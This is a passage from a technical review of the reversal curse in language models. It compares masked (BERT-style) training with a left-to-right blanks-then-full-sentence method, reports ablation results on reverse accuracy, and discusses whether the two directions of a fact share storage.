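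They compared it with two ways of making the source a target. One was a BERT-style model, which reads in both directions and fills in blanks. The other, from *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025), works with an ordinary left-to-right model. It puts a sentence with blanks before the complete sentence, as in "(blank) directed Journey. Daphne directed Journey", and trains the model to write the complete sentence. The model has already read "Journey" when it has to write "Daphne".

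Pan and colleagues' method keeps the left-to-right architecture and next-token cross-entropy, and changes only what the model sees before it predicts the source. On the 1,000-entity dataset, where Coda-Forno and colleagues trained every model from scratch, the method raised reverse accuracy from about zero to 99.5%, with no blanks in the test question.

They then repeated both kinds of training without ever hiding the source. They did this for three of the four datasets.

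| Dataset | Fill in blanks | Blanks, then full sentence | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entities | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns are a fair comparison only for the 1,000-entity dataset, because the other results compare BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, to Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The last column matters most. For the left-to-right model, a training example without a hidden source looks like "Daphne directed (blank). Daphne directed Journey". The model still has to predict "Daphne" in the second part, but it can copy the name from the first. As in the experiment with padded strings, reversal failed even though the source was a target, because the model never had to predict the source from its partner.

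Another ablation shows that word order does not decide which direction a model learns. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a BERT-style model on forward sentences, hiding the source and the relation but never the target. The model scored 0% on the forward question, "Daphne directed (blank)", even though Journey had appeared in that position in every training example of the fact. This is the reversal curse with the roles exchanged. A simple lookup table would behave the same way, because this training raises the weight from Journey to Daphne but not the one from Daphne to Journey.

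On the 1,000-entity dataset, the left-to-right model had some success in every setup that sometimes hid the source, but the BERT-style model succeeded reliably only in setups that sometimes hid both the source and the target. The lookup table does not explain why the target also had to be hidden for the BERT-style model.

Predicting the source from the target is also not necessary in every model. With the identity bridge, Ma and colleagues got nearly 50% of reverse questions right, although their model never had to predict Alice when Bob was in the context. Wang and Sun's single-embedding models reversed facts they had seen in one direction only. In these cases, the link from target to source came from shared parameters and other training examples. The ablations show that Coda-Forno and colleagues' models could not form the link this way.

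### Whether the two directions share an entry

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that their successful models store a fact and its reverse as two entries, whereas Jeon and colleagues describe shared storage. The two claims need not conflict, because they concern different pairs of questions.

| Question | Answer | Effective weight it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Daphne directed (blank) | Journey | Daphne → Journey |
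| (blank) directed Journey | Daphne | Journey → Daphne |
| Journey directed-by (blank) | Daphne | Journey → Daphne |

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the first question with the third. These depend on different weights even in the model of Jeon and colleagues, so that model also predicts two entries. The sharing they describe is between the second question and the third. Comparing the internal states for the second and third questions would test whether deep models share storage in this way, but Coda-Forno and colleagues did not do this.

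Another of Coda-Forno and colleagues' results does go beyond Jeon and colleagues' one-layer theory. They gave the successful models a question with the entities swapped but the relation unchanged, such as "Journey directed (blank)". A model that had only learned that Daphne and Journey go together would answer "Daphne". A one-layer model would be prone to this mistake, because in its formula Journey's evidence for Daphne is the same whichever relation word is present. The trained models never made the mistake in either of the two datasets tested, so they must use the relation to decide whether the stored link applies.

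Masked training thus leaves the model with less to infer than its reverse scores suggest. It trains the link from Journey to Daphne directly, and the model then has to use that link with a different word order and relation word. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) use the term "latent learning" for something more demanding: learning information that the current task does not require but a later one might. The term comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze, and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. *Latent learning* argues that training a model's weights mostly fails to produce this kind of learning. It proposes retrieving the original training example and putting it in the prompt, where models can already reverse it, so that nobody has to decide during training which questions will come up later.
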